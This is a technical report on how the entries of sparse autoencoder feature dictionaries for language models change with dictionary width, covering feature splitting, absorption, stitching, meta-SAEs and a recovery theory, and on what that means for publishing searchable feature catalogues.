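# Designing published feature dictionaries when features change with dictionary size

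## What a feature dictionary is and why its size changes its entries

A feature dictionary is a list of patterns that researchers extract from a language model's internal activity, in the hope that each one stands for something a person can recognise, such as a comma, a city or a kind of computer code. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, publish these dictionaries with labels, examples and a search box. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a few entries at a time. Researchers choose the number of entries before training starts, and that number affects what the entries represent. A broad entry in a small dictionary may split into several narrow entries in a larger one, or it may remain but no longer cover some of its cases.

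### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called the activation. These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small model with a layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favour superposition as the explanation, meaning that the model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons. On this account, the directions overlap, but they interfere little with each other as long as only a few properties are present at once.

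A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the blend. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into $m$ numbers, nearly all of them zero:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}x + b^{enc})$$

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of vectors:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each of the $m$ slots is a latent, and $m$ is the width of the dictionary. Latent $i$ fires on a token when $f_i(x) > 0$, and it then adds its decoder direction, the vector $d_i$, to the reconstruction. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one token, so a low L0 means a sparse description.

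Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower a loss, averaged over a very large number of activations (8 billion for Bricken and colleagues). In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the loss on one activation is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty must include the length of each decoder direction, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. TopK designs instead fix the number of active latents and drop the penalty.

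Nothing in the studied model determines $m$ or $\lambda$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. In each of the three, fewer than 300 latents fired per token on average.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses "feature" for a concept that the model itself represents and "latent" for a learned entry, which may or may not match a feature. This distinction matters in the rest of the report.

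### From latents to a catalogue

A newly trained latent has an index but no name. To name it, a publisher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and has another language model briefly describe what they share. This is cheap enough to do on a large scale. EleutherAI, a research group, put the cost of labelling 1.5 million latents of the model GPT-2 at 1,300 dollars with Llama 3.1 or 8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about 200,000 for earlier methods.

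Neuronpedia, an open-source platform, hosts dictionaries from many groups, including recent ones for the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models. Users can search over 50 million latents and other vectors by label, or paste in text to see which latents activate on it. A typical entry, for latent 26390 in a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, shows the label "words and phrases related to searching or seeking", the name of the model that wrote the label, and the latents with the most similar directions. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, an entry also shows the text that activates the latent most strongly and the output tokens that the latent makes more or less likely, and includes a box where users can test the latent on their own text.

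An entry's address consists of the model, the dictionary and the index, so a concept has a separate page for each latent that seems to match it in each dictionary. Lin (2025) notes in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* that one of the search tools, which lists the top latents for every token of a text, works on a single dictionary at a time, so users have to choose a width before searching.

A label written from a latent's strongest examples describes where the latent fires, but not where it should have fired and did not. Templeton and colleagues report that they found sensitivity, meaning whether a latent fires when its concept is present, harder to measure than whether the concept is present when the latent fires.

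### Splitting, absorption and composition

Bricken and colleagues first described how entries change as a dictionary grows. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode readable text. The researchers understood the third only after decoding some examples. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents. This replacement of one broad latent by several narrower ones is called feature splitting. It can be useful, since the narrow latents may be the ones somebody is looking for, and here they revealed a distinction nobody had thought to test for.

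Feature absorption occurs when a broad latent fails to fire on cases that a narrower latent has taken over, and it is much easier to miss. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Google's Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that looks like a detector for tokens starting with S. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fires instead. The researchers trained a simple classifier to locate the model's "starts with S" direction. The "short" latent is only about a fifth as well aligned with that direction as the S latent, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first removed its "starts with S" component, switching it off had no significant effect. The "short"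 latent therefore carries the first-letter information for this word, an exception missing from the S latent's label.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the difference between a clean split and absorption in terms of sets of inputs. After a clean split, the narrow latents overlap little and together fire on roughly the inputs that the broad latent used to cover. After absorption, a broad latent remains but doesn't fire on some inputs that belong to its concept.

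Feature composition is the merging of independent features into one latent, and it doesn't require one concept to be broader than another. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A wider dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that "blue square" needs only one active latent but "blue" has no entry.

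### The comma worked through

The sparsity penalty causes a dictionary's entries to change with its size. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses punctuation as an example. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so punctuation is a parent feature and comma is its child, present only when the parent is.

Suppose the comma, the full stop and the question mark are equally common. Let $p$ be the direction for punctuation, and let $c$, $s$ and $q$ be the directions for the three marks. All four have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The activation is then $p + c$ on a comma, $p + s$ on a full stop and $p + q$ on a question mark.

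Most people would write this dictionary with a parent latent with direction $p$ and three child latents with directions $c$, $s$ and $q$. On a comma, the parent and the comma latent both fire with strength 1 and rebuild $p + c$ exactly, so the penalty is $2\lambda$.

If we delete the parent and add $p$ to each child, three latents remain, with directions $p + c$, $p + s$ and $p + q$. On a comma, only the first fires, and it also rebuilds $p + c$ exactly. Its direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. The loss contains only the reconstruction error and the penalty, and the error is zero in both dictionaries, so the dictionary without a punctuation entry has the lower loss. It also uses one fewer latent.

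This happens more in wide dictionaries because merged latents need a slot for every child. A narrow dictionary has to cover the whole language with few entries, so it may have only one slot for punctuation. The table gives the best solution with one active latent per token for one, two and three slots, with the four-latent dictionary for comparison.

| Latents for punctuation | What they fire on | Mean squared error | Active latents per token | Penalty, in units of λ |
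|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all three marks | 0.67 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | commas; the other two marks | 0.33 | 1 | 1.29 |
| 3 | commas; full stops; question marks | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 4 | all three marks; and each mark separately | 0 | 2 | 2.00 |

With one slot, the best direction is $p$ plus the average of the three marks, which gives a usable punctuation latent. With two, one mark (the comma, say) gets its own latent and the broad latent becomes "punctuation except commas", which is absorption. With three, the broad latent disappears. A fourth slot does not bring it back, because the last row has a higher loss than the row above it.

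Nabeshima (2024), in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, saw much the same sequence in a small language model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. Its counterpart in a dictionary of 1,000 often did not fire on Lily and Sue, which now had their own separate latents. In an ordinary dictionary of 25,000, the closest match fired only on variants of "she".

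The example assumes tidy directions and equal frequencies, but the pressure does not depend on the frequencies. Chanin and colleagues prove a general version for a parent $f_1$ and a child $f_2$ at right angles. They move a share $\delta$ of the parent into the child's latent, whose decoder direction becomes $f_2 + \delta f_1$, and adjust the encoder so that the parent's latent fires with strength $1 - \delta$ when the child is present. The reconstruction is then

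$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

which is exact for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1. If parent and child occur together with probability $p_{11}$, and the parent alone with probability $p_{10}$, the average penalty is $p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$. It falls steadily until the parent's latent is silent on the child. Their proof adds up raw firing strengths. Weighting these by the length of the decoder direction, as in the loss above, changes the cost of a joint occurrence to $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls all the way, from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$.

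A proof that a better solution exists does not guarantee that training finds it, so they also trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered each one. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing when the child was present. With some variation in the parent's strength, its latent still fired weakly alongside the child, at about a fifth of its normal level in one sample. A milder form of absorption also appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. Fixing the number of active latents does not prevent absorption, since the researchers also found it in TopK dictionaries of a real language model.

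*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, a 2026 theory paper, gives a more abstract reason why hierarchies in particular cause problems. According to the paper, dictionary learning is stable for features where turning one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. A punctuation feature and a comma feature break that condition, because turning off punctuation turns off the comma too.

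### What users need, and what training supplies

A researcher tracing a behaviour wants to follow a short chain of latents from the input to the output. Nabeshima observes that if the model relies on a token being a name, one "name" latent is more useful than a hundred latents for particular names. Another chain may depend on the specific name Lily, and some chains need both general and specific latents at the same place in the model. The researcher rarely knows in advance which kind a chain will need.

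An auditor searching for a concept, such as deception or bias, can work with narrow or broad entries, but not with entries that have hidden exceptions. Absorption is the worst case because the auditor finds an entry whose label and top examples fit the concept, yet the latent still misses some cases. The risk probably grows with dictionary size, since *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes absorption as more severe in wider autoencoders.

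Customers steering a model want each control to match its label. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* presents a chat interface that the company Goodfire built for steering Llama 3 8B with a sparse autoencoder. Steering with a latent typically means adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the activations. In the three-latent dictionary above, turning up the comma latent adds both $p$ and $c$, and no latent controls punctuation in general. Averaging the three latents' directions would provide a general control, $p + (c + s + q)/3$, which is exactly the direction of the single latent in the narrowest dictionary. However, a user can recover this parent latent's direction only if they already know which latents to average.

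Bricken and colleagues were not very concerned about dictionary size. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. Later tests of whether dictionaries are complete and whether their entries are indivisible have made that conjecture hard to defend. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of size is subjective, and advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

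That is reasonable advice for people who train dictionaries for their own projects, but a publisher has to fix the entries before knowing who will search them or why. The training loss is a poor guide, because it is lower for the dictionary without a punctuation entry than for the one with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a more extreme case, a distribution on which 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieve a lower combined error and penalty than the best possible pair. If training does not single out a level of detail, can a publisher offer one that the researcher, the auditor and the customer can all use?

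## Evidence that no single dictionary size is complete or atomic

If one dictionary were the correct one, a publisher would not have to choose a level of detail. Leask and colleagues say this would require a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it lacks no feature) and atomic (its entries have no smaller parts).

If a catalogue's entries are not unique, another team that trains a dictionary on the same model will get a different list, and an auditor's findings may depend on which list they used. If the list is incomplete, failing to find a concept in it is not evidence that the model lacks the concept. If an entry is not atomic, a customer who amplifies it also amplifies everything else it contains.

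### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measuring whether the reconstruction improved, a method they call SAE stitching. They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the width from 768 up to 98,304 latents. The mean squared error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. This improvement could come from covering new features or from covering the old ones more finely.

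Stitching can separate these possibilities because a reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent. A stitched dictionary takes a set $A$ of latents from the small dictionary and a set $B$ from the large one:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in A} f_i(x)\, d_i + \sum_{j \in B} f'_j(x)\, d'_j$$

The bias $b$ is a weighted average of the two dictionaries' biases, which are almost identical in practice. Adding a latent from the large dictionary lowers the error if the latent carries information that the small dictionary lacks. If the small dictionary already has that information, the sum counts it twice and the error tends to rise.

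There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers first sort the latents by direction. For each latent $j$ in the large dictionary, they find the most similar decoder direction in the small one:

$$s_j = \max_i \frac{d'_j \cdot d_i}{\|d'_j\|\,\|d_i\|}$$

This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A latent counts as novel if its $s_j$ is below a threshold, which is 0.7 for GPT-2. Otherwise it counts as a reconstruction latent, meaning that it mostly captures information already covered.

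By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary are novel compared with the smallest, which has 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error is 0.589 higher on text where this latent fires than on other text, while the larger dictionary's error is 0.293 higher. Adding the novel latents to the smaller dictionary one at a time lowered its error in 628 cases and raised it in 29. Adding all 657 lowered it by almost 10%.

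Adding most of the remaining 879 latents raises the error, so the researchers swap them in for small-dictionary latents instead. They link a small-dictionary latent to a large-dictionary latent whenever their similarity exceeds the threshold, and treat all latents that connect, directly or through others, as one group. They then replace the group's small-dictionary latents with its large-dictionary ones. A group with one latent from each dictionary is the same entry in both. A group with one small-dictionary latent and several large-dictionary latents is feature splitting. Some groups also contain a large-dictionary latent linked to several small-dictionary ones, which suggests composition, as with "blue square".

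Adding novel latents raises L0, because more latents fire on each token, and swapping groups almost always lowers it. The researchers made all the additions and then all the swaps, moving gradually from the 768-wide dictionary to the 1,536-wide one, and then through three more doublings to 12,288. The procedure also worked on two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google's published collection, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

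So the smaller dictionary in each pair lacks features that the larger one contains, and a publisher who offers only a small dictionary leaves them out. The test can't show whether the largest dictionary in a series also lacks features, because there is no larger one to take latents from.

A dictionary can be incomplete even when it has the right number of entries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all from the most frequent. A TopK autoencoder did best, at 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations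 reasonably well while missing most of the rare features, which are often what an auditor is looking for.

### What a similarity threshold can miss

Leask and colleagues chose their similarity thresholds by examining the data, and used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope. A latent whose closest match has a similarity of 0.5 would therefore count as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction latent in Gemma, so the shares of novel latents in the two models can't be compared.

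The sorting is also imperfect within GPT-2. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 281 lowered the error when the researchers simply added them. This may be because the L1 sparsity penalty makes latents fire more weakly than the best reconstruction requires. A near-duplicate can then lower the error by making up the shortfall, without adding a new concept. The same effect may have helped some of the 657.

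The punctuation example from the previous section shows what the threshold responds to. Suppose the small dictionary has one punctuation latent, with direction $p + (c + s + q)/3$. The table compares it with three latents that a wider dictionary might contain.

| Latent in the wider dictionary | Direction | Similarity to the punctuation latent | Class at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, with punctuation merged in | $p + c$ | 0.82 | reconstruction |
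| Comma only | $c$ | 0.29 | novel |
| Punctuation except commas | $p + (s + q)/2$ | 0.94 | reconstruction |

Both comma latents fire on exactly the same tokens and would get the same label in a catalogue, but only the plain one is novel. The error test gives the same classification. Adding the plain latent cuts the squared error on a comma from 0.67 to 0.33, whereas adding the merged one counts punctuation twice and raises the error to 1.33. "Novel" therefore means that a latent adds a direction the small dictionary can't supply, not necessarily a concept that a reader would find new.

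The last row matters more for catalogues. Its latent never fires on a comma, but has almost the same decoder direction as the latent that does. Absorption affects when a latent fires, and the decoder direction does not determine that. A publisher who matched entries by direction would count these two latents as the same and miss this difference in firing.

The threshold can also wrongly classify a latent as novel. "Blue square", the sum of two equal and independent parts, has a similarity of 0.71 to each, just over the threshold. A latent made of three such parts has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so it would count as novel even if the small dictionary already had all three.

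How often this happens in real dictionaries is unclear. Leask and colleagues compared directions with firing patterns for their two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, and the two measures agreed closely above a similarity of 0.5 (R² = 0.87). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found more exceptions when they compared latents within single dictionaries. In a dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M, a latent that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessives such as "whose" have a decoder similarity of 0.74. In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Across many dictionaries, 21.5% of same-dictionary pairs with similar decoder directions fired in largely separate places. Training discourages latents in the same dictionary from firing redundantly on the same token, so the figure for pairs from different dictionaries may well be lower.

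### Training the same dictionary twice

Even dictionaries of the same size may contain different latents, because training starts from random values that differ between runs. This was a minor issue in the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, where 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 in another dictionary of the same size.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got much lower figures. They trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting values, and matched the latents one-to-one to maximize their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same match by encoder vector and by decoder vector, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for both. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared in dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, and 30% in dictionaries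 of about 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Even when they compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the others.

The stricter definition probably explains some of the difference, but Paulo and Belrose also point to the dictionaries' design and size. Their main dictionaries used TopK, and the ones they trained with an L1 penalty, as in the GPT-2 study, overlapped more. Overlap also shrank as dictionary width grew. A publisher who switches from a small dictionary to a larger one to cover missing features may therefore get a list that depends more on the random initialization.

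Many of the unshared latents are still interpretable. One Pythia run produced a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its firing well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). The latent matched to it in the other run was nearly unrelated and had a vague label about characters inside longer words. Someone searching the second run's dictionary for this concept might not find it, even though both runs used the same model and training data.

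Differences between training runs may do limited damage in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a latent similar to a given one reappears in a new run. The stable latents contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to specific, rare strings of text. In an artificial example, separate runs found the same small subspace but divided it into latents differently. If that also holds in real models, the choice of starting values should have little effect on common concepts but more on the fine-grained entries of a wide dictionary.

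### Taking Einstein apart

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained what they call a meta-SAE. It is an ordinary sparse autoencoder except for its training data, which are the decoder directions of another dictionary instead of a model's activations. It approximates each direction $d_i$ as a sum of a few meta-latent directions $u_k$:

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_k g_k(d_i)\, u_k$$

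A meta-SAE trained on the latent directions of the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents explained 55% of the variance in those directions, with an average of four meta-latents active per latent. It had only 2,304 meta-latents, about one for every 21 directions. If the latents were unrelated units, so few shared parts should not explain that much of the variance.

The parts often make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby includes sports, words starting with R, and references to Ireland. To test this on a larger scale, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o-mini write a description of each meta-latent. They then gave it the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description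 from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of a random sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The test isn't especially demanding, because the four wrong options were random latents. Descriptions mentioning science, space and Germany are enough to tell Einstein from rugby, but they might not be enough if another option were a similar latent, such as one for Max Planck.

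The meta-latents also resemble the latents of a smaller dictionary trained directly on the activations. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary dictionary of similar size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. A narrow latent in a large dictionary is therefore roughly a sum of broad latents from a small one. In the three-latent punctuation dictionary, $p$ is such a shared part.

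### Whether the model uses the parts

A person can recognise "scientist" and "German" in Einstein, but the model may not represent them separately. A meta-SAE is itself a sparse autoencoder with a chosen width, and the same pressures that shape any other dictionary determine its parts. Leask and colleagues report that the latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Texts about Android tend to mention Californian cities, but the cities are hardly a component of the concept. The meta-SAE also leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, and whatever is specific to Einstein may be in that remainder.

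Readable labels are weak evidence that the parts a meta-SAE finds are real. Korznikov and colleagues compared normally trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with versions in which they fixed the decoder directions or the encoder at random values, or kept the directions close to a random start. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. They did not test meta-SAEs, but the five-way matching test relies on the same kind of automatic description. A figure such as 55% of variance explained is also weak evidence, because dictionaries trained on their artificial data explained 71% while recovering fewer than a tenth of the true features.

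Changing the model's behaviour would be better evidence, and the meta-SAE researchers tried this on a small scale. They removed three of the meta-latents that make up GPT-2's Tokyo latent and added one from its Paris latent. The model then favoured French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency, but still placed the city in Japan and Asia. Swapping the whole Tokyo latent for the Paris latent changed all four facts, so the parts seem to have some separate effects. However, the experiment covered only three cities, the researchers found which combinations of meta-latents worked by trying them all, and they could not edit many combinations of facts. One meta-latent that made the model place Tokyo in France appeared to represent words ending in "-us", which is hard to explain if the parts are the model's own units.

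None of this refutes the narrow claim that latents are not atomic, which requires only that thousands of decoder directions share parts that a much shorter list can capture. The stronger claim, that "scientist" is a more basic unit of the model's computation than "Einstein", requires evidence about what later layers do with each. Zhang and Wang make the more general point that a dictionary can meet all their criteria for good units and still be unsuitable for causal explanations, because those depend on how later layers use a latent in a given context.

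A catalogue's entries also may not need to be atomic. Levinson (2026) remarks in *MetaSAEs* that Einstein may be a perfectly good use of a slot, and is more concerned about latents that mix different meanings. Levinson trained a meta-SAE alongside the main dictionary and penalised the main dictionary for every direction that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 Large, a latent for the word "too" was replaced by one for "excessively" and another for "also". The overall gains were modest. Latents' tendency to fire together fell by 7.5%, and the average score of their labels rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance, but only 51.6% of matched latents improved. Reconstruction error grew by 9.3%, and a stronger penalty worsened both the error and latents' tendency to fire together. Results on Gemma 2 9B were preliminary. Training can apparently make latents somewhat less divisible,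 but not atomic.

### Choosing a size for a task

Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no dictionary close in size to the one with 34 million latents that Templeton and colleagues trained. They say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and their methods don't identify any. Their methods also don't determine which dictionary width to use, so they advise choosing it by task.

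They give some evidence that the best width varies. On eight datasets, they measured how well a single GPT-2 latent could predict a known property, such as whether an Amazon review is positive or which language a text is in. Accuracy did not steadily rise or fall with width, and the pattern differed between datasets. They also ran targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing the latents for one class leaves other classes unaffected. Scores tended to fall as dictionaries grew. Chanin audited this metric in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends against using it to evaluate sparse autoencoders, so that result now deserves little weight.

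Zhang and Wang help explain why the right dictionary size depends on the task. They criticise earlier work for adopting criteria such as atomicity and completeness without first saying what the entries are for. A dictionary is too small or too large only relative to a chosen set of concepts to explain. If it is too small, it omits or mixes some of those concepts, and if it is too large, it has unused or duplicate entries. In the punctuation example, a dictionary needs one latent if the only concept of interest is punctuation, three if the concepts are the individual marks, and four if they include both.

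A user who wants both might still hope to get them from a large enough dictionary. The GPT-2 experiments don't rule this out. They show that small dictionaries have gaps and that many latents in a wide one are divisible, but not that broad latents must disappear as width grows. Many latents seem to persist. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found that about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger size up to 131,072.

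## The argument that one large dictionary can hold coarse and fine features

Peng and colleagues' finding of persistent latents is one test of a broader theory of what language models represent. The theory implies that a growing dictionary keeps its common entries and adds rarer ones, rather than replacing broad entries with narrow ones. A large enough dictionary would then contain both a punctuation feature and a comma feature, and a publisher could release that dictionary alone.

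### Three assumptions and a uniqueness theorem

The theory assumes that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, a_i$$

Each direction $a_i$ belongs to one feature, which Peng and colleagues call an atom. The strength $z_i$ is zero unless that atom is present. The number of atoms, $M$, may be far larger than the number of dimensions in the activation, but at most $K$ atoms are present at once.

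A second assumption is that the activation determines which atoms are present and how strongly, so two different combinations of $K$ atoms must never produce the same vector. Their difference involves at most $2K$ directions. The formal condition is therefore that no mixture of $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling out.

The inputs must also include every set of $K$ atoms occurring together, with relative strengths that vary. The coloured shapes in the earlier example don't meet this requirement. No shape has two colours, and if "blue" and "square" are each either present or absent, a single "blue square" latent can rebuild their sum exactly. One direction could not do this if the strength of "blue" varied while that of "square" stayed the same.

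Under these assumptions, Peng and colleagues prove that the atoms are the only efficient dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly. No dictionary can do this with fewer than $K$ active latents per input. An exact dictionary with the same $M$ and $K$ must contain the same atoms. One with fewer than $M$ latents must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs, so a publisher could not shorten the dictionary without making some descriptions at least twice as long.

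This would be close to the canonical set that Leask and colleagues looked for but didn't find. But the theorem doesn't show that atoms exist, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion might be a reason to doubt the assumptions.

### What a dictionary recovers when it is too small

Nobody knows $M$ for a real model, and it is probably much larger than any dictionary. The result that matters most for catalogues is therefore the recovery principle, which covers dictionaries with too few latents. Number the atoms from most to least frequent, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$. A dictionary of width $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

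$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

$T(m)$ is the tail mass, the combined frequency of all atoms outside the $m$ most frequent. The constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that one latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and fires on nearly the same inputs.

A dictionary made of the $m$ most frequent atoms has errors only from rarer atoms, so its average error is at most $K$ times the tail mass. A trained dictionary close to the best possible one must have a similarly low error. If it failed to represent an atom much more frequent than the whole tail, its errors on inputs with that atom would push its average error above this limit.

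How many atoms this guarantees depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. Suppose they follow a power law, with $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. For $\beta$ above 1, the tail mass is roughly proportional to $m^{1-\beta}$, so the condition holds for about the first $m^{1-1/\beta}$ atoms, up to a constant. With $\beta = 2$, the frequency of atom $i$ falls as $1/i^2$ and the tail mass as $1/m$, so the guarantee covers the first $\sqrt{m/C}$ atoms. If $C$ were 1, that would be 64 atoms at a width of 4,096 and 362 at a width of 131,072. Quadrupling the width would double the number of guaranteed atoms but halve their share of the dictionary.

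Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations, so the bound is probably loose. The theorem also requires the dictionary to use no more than $K$ active latents and to have an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and training may not meet these conditions. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders with an L1 penalty on artificial data with 256 known features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the autoencoders recovered all the features, and their latents fired 10 to 28 times as densely as the true features. A further 2,200 runs with a faster training method also failed, although all the autoencoders were wide enough to succeed. These results show that training can fall well short of the theorem's conditions. They don't contradict the theorem, because the autoencoders used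 far too many active latents for it to apply.

### How the theory treats parents and children

The recovery principle requires that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other. A comma never occurs without punctuation, so the principle does not cover that pair. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate version for families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child occurs each time the parent does. A dictionary recovers all three atoms in a family if the parent's frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of the families beyond the first $m/3$.

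This version guarantees when the latents fire, but not their directions. If punctuation has strength $u$ and the comma has strength $v$, then for any number $t$

$$u\,p + v\,c = (u + t v)\,p + v\,(c - t p)$$

When $t \geq 0$, both latents fire on exactly the right inputs, so an auditor would find no missing cases. Steering might still surprise a customer, because turning up a comma latent with direction $c - tp$ also turns down punctuation.

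Absorption corresponds to a negative $t$, which moves part of the parent into the child's latent. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, parent and child have equal strengths, so the parent's latent can stay off without causing any error. Peng and colleagues assume that the child is sometimes much stronger than the parent. A negative $t$ would then require the parent's latent to fire with a negative strength, which an autoencoder doesn't allow. Whether a wide dictionary can keep its parent latents intact therefore depends partly on how strengths vary in real models, which neither proof establishes.

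### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector so that a search engine can find similar texts. The researchers trained TopK dictionaries of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million vectors. They allowed 32 active latents per vector at widths up to 4,096, 64 at larger widths up to 32,768, and 128 at the two largest widths.

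A latent counts as persistent if its direction has a one-to-one match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table shows the share of latents that are persistent at three widths. For Gemini, it also shows the share of latents with a match in a dictionary of the same width trained from a different random start.

| Width | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched after retraining at the same width, Gemini |
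|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

The last column helps explain why latents fail to persist. At a width of 512, nearly all latents reappear after retraining, but many have no match in some larger dictionary, so changing the width must change many entries. At 32,768, almost half the latents have no match even in another dictionary of the same width. Most of the failures there may come from random initialization rather than from a change in how coarse or fine the features are.

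As the theory predicts, frequent latents were more likely to persist. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, frequency separated persistent latents from the rest with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The link looks weaker in a small language model. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M from different random starts. The AUC for predicting from frequency which latents would reappear was only 0.61. They excluded latents that rarely fired, which probably lowered the figure, but under the recovery principle we would expect a stronger link.

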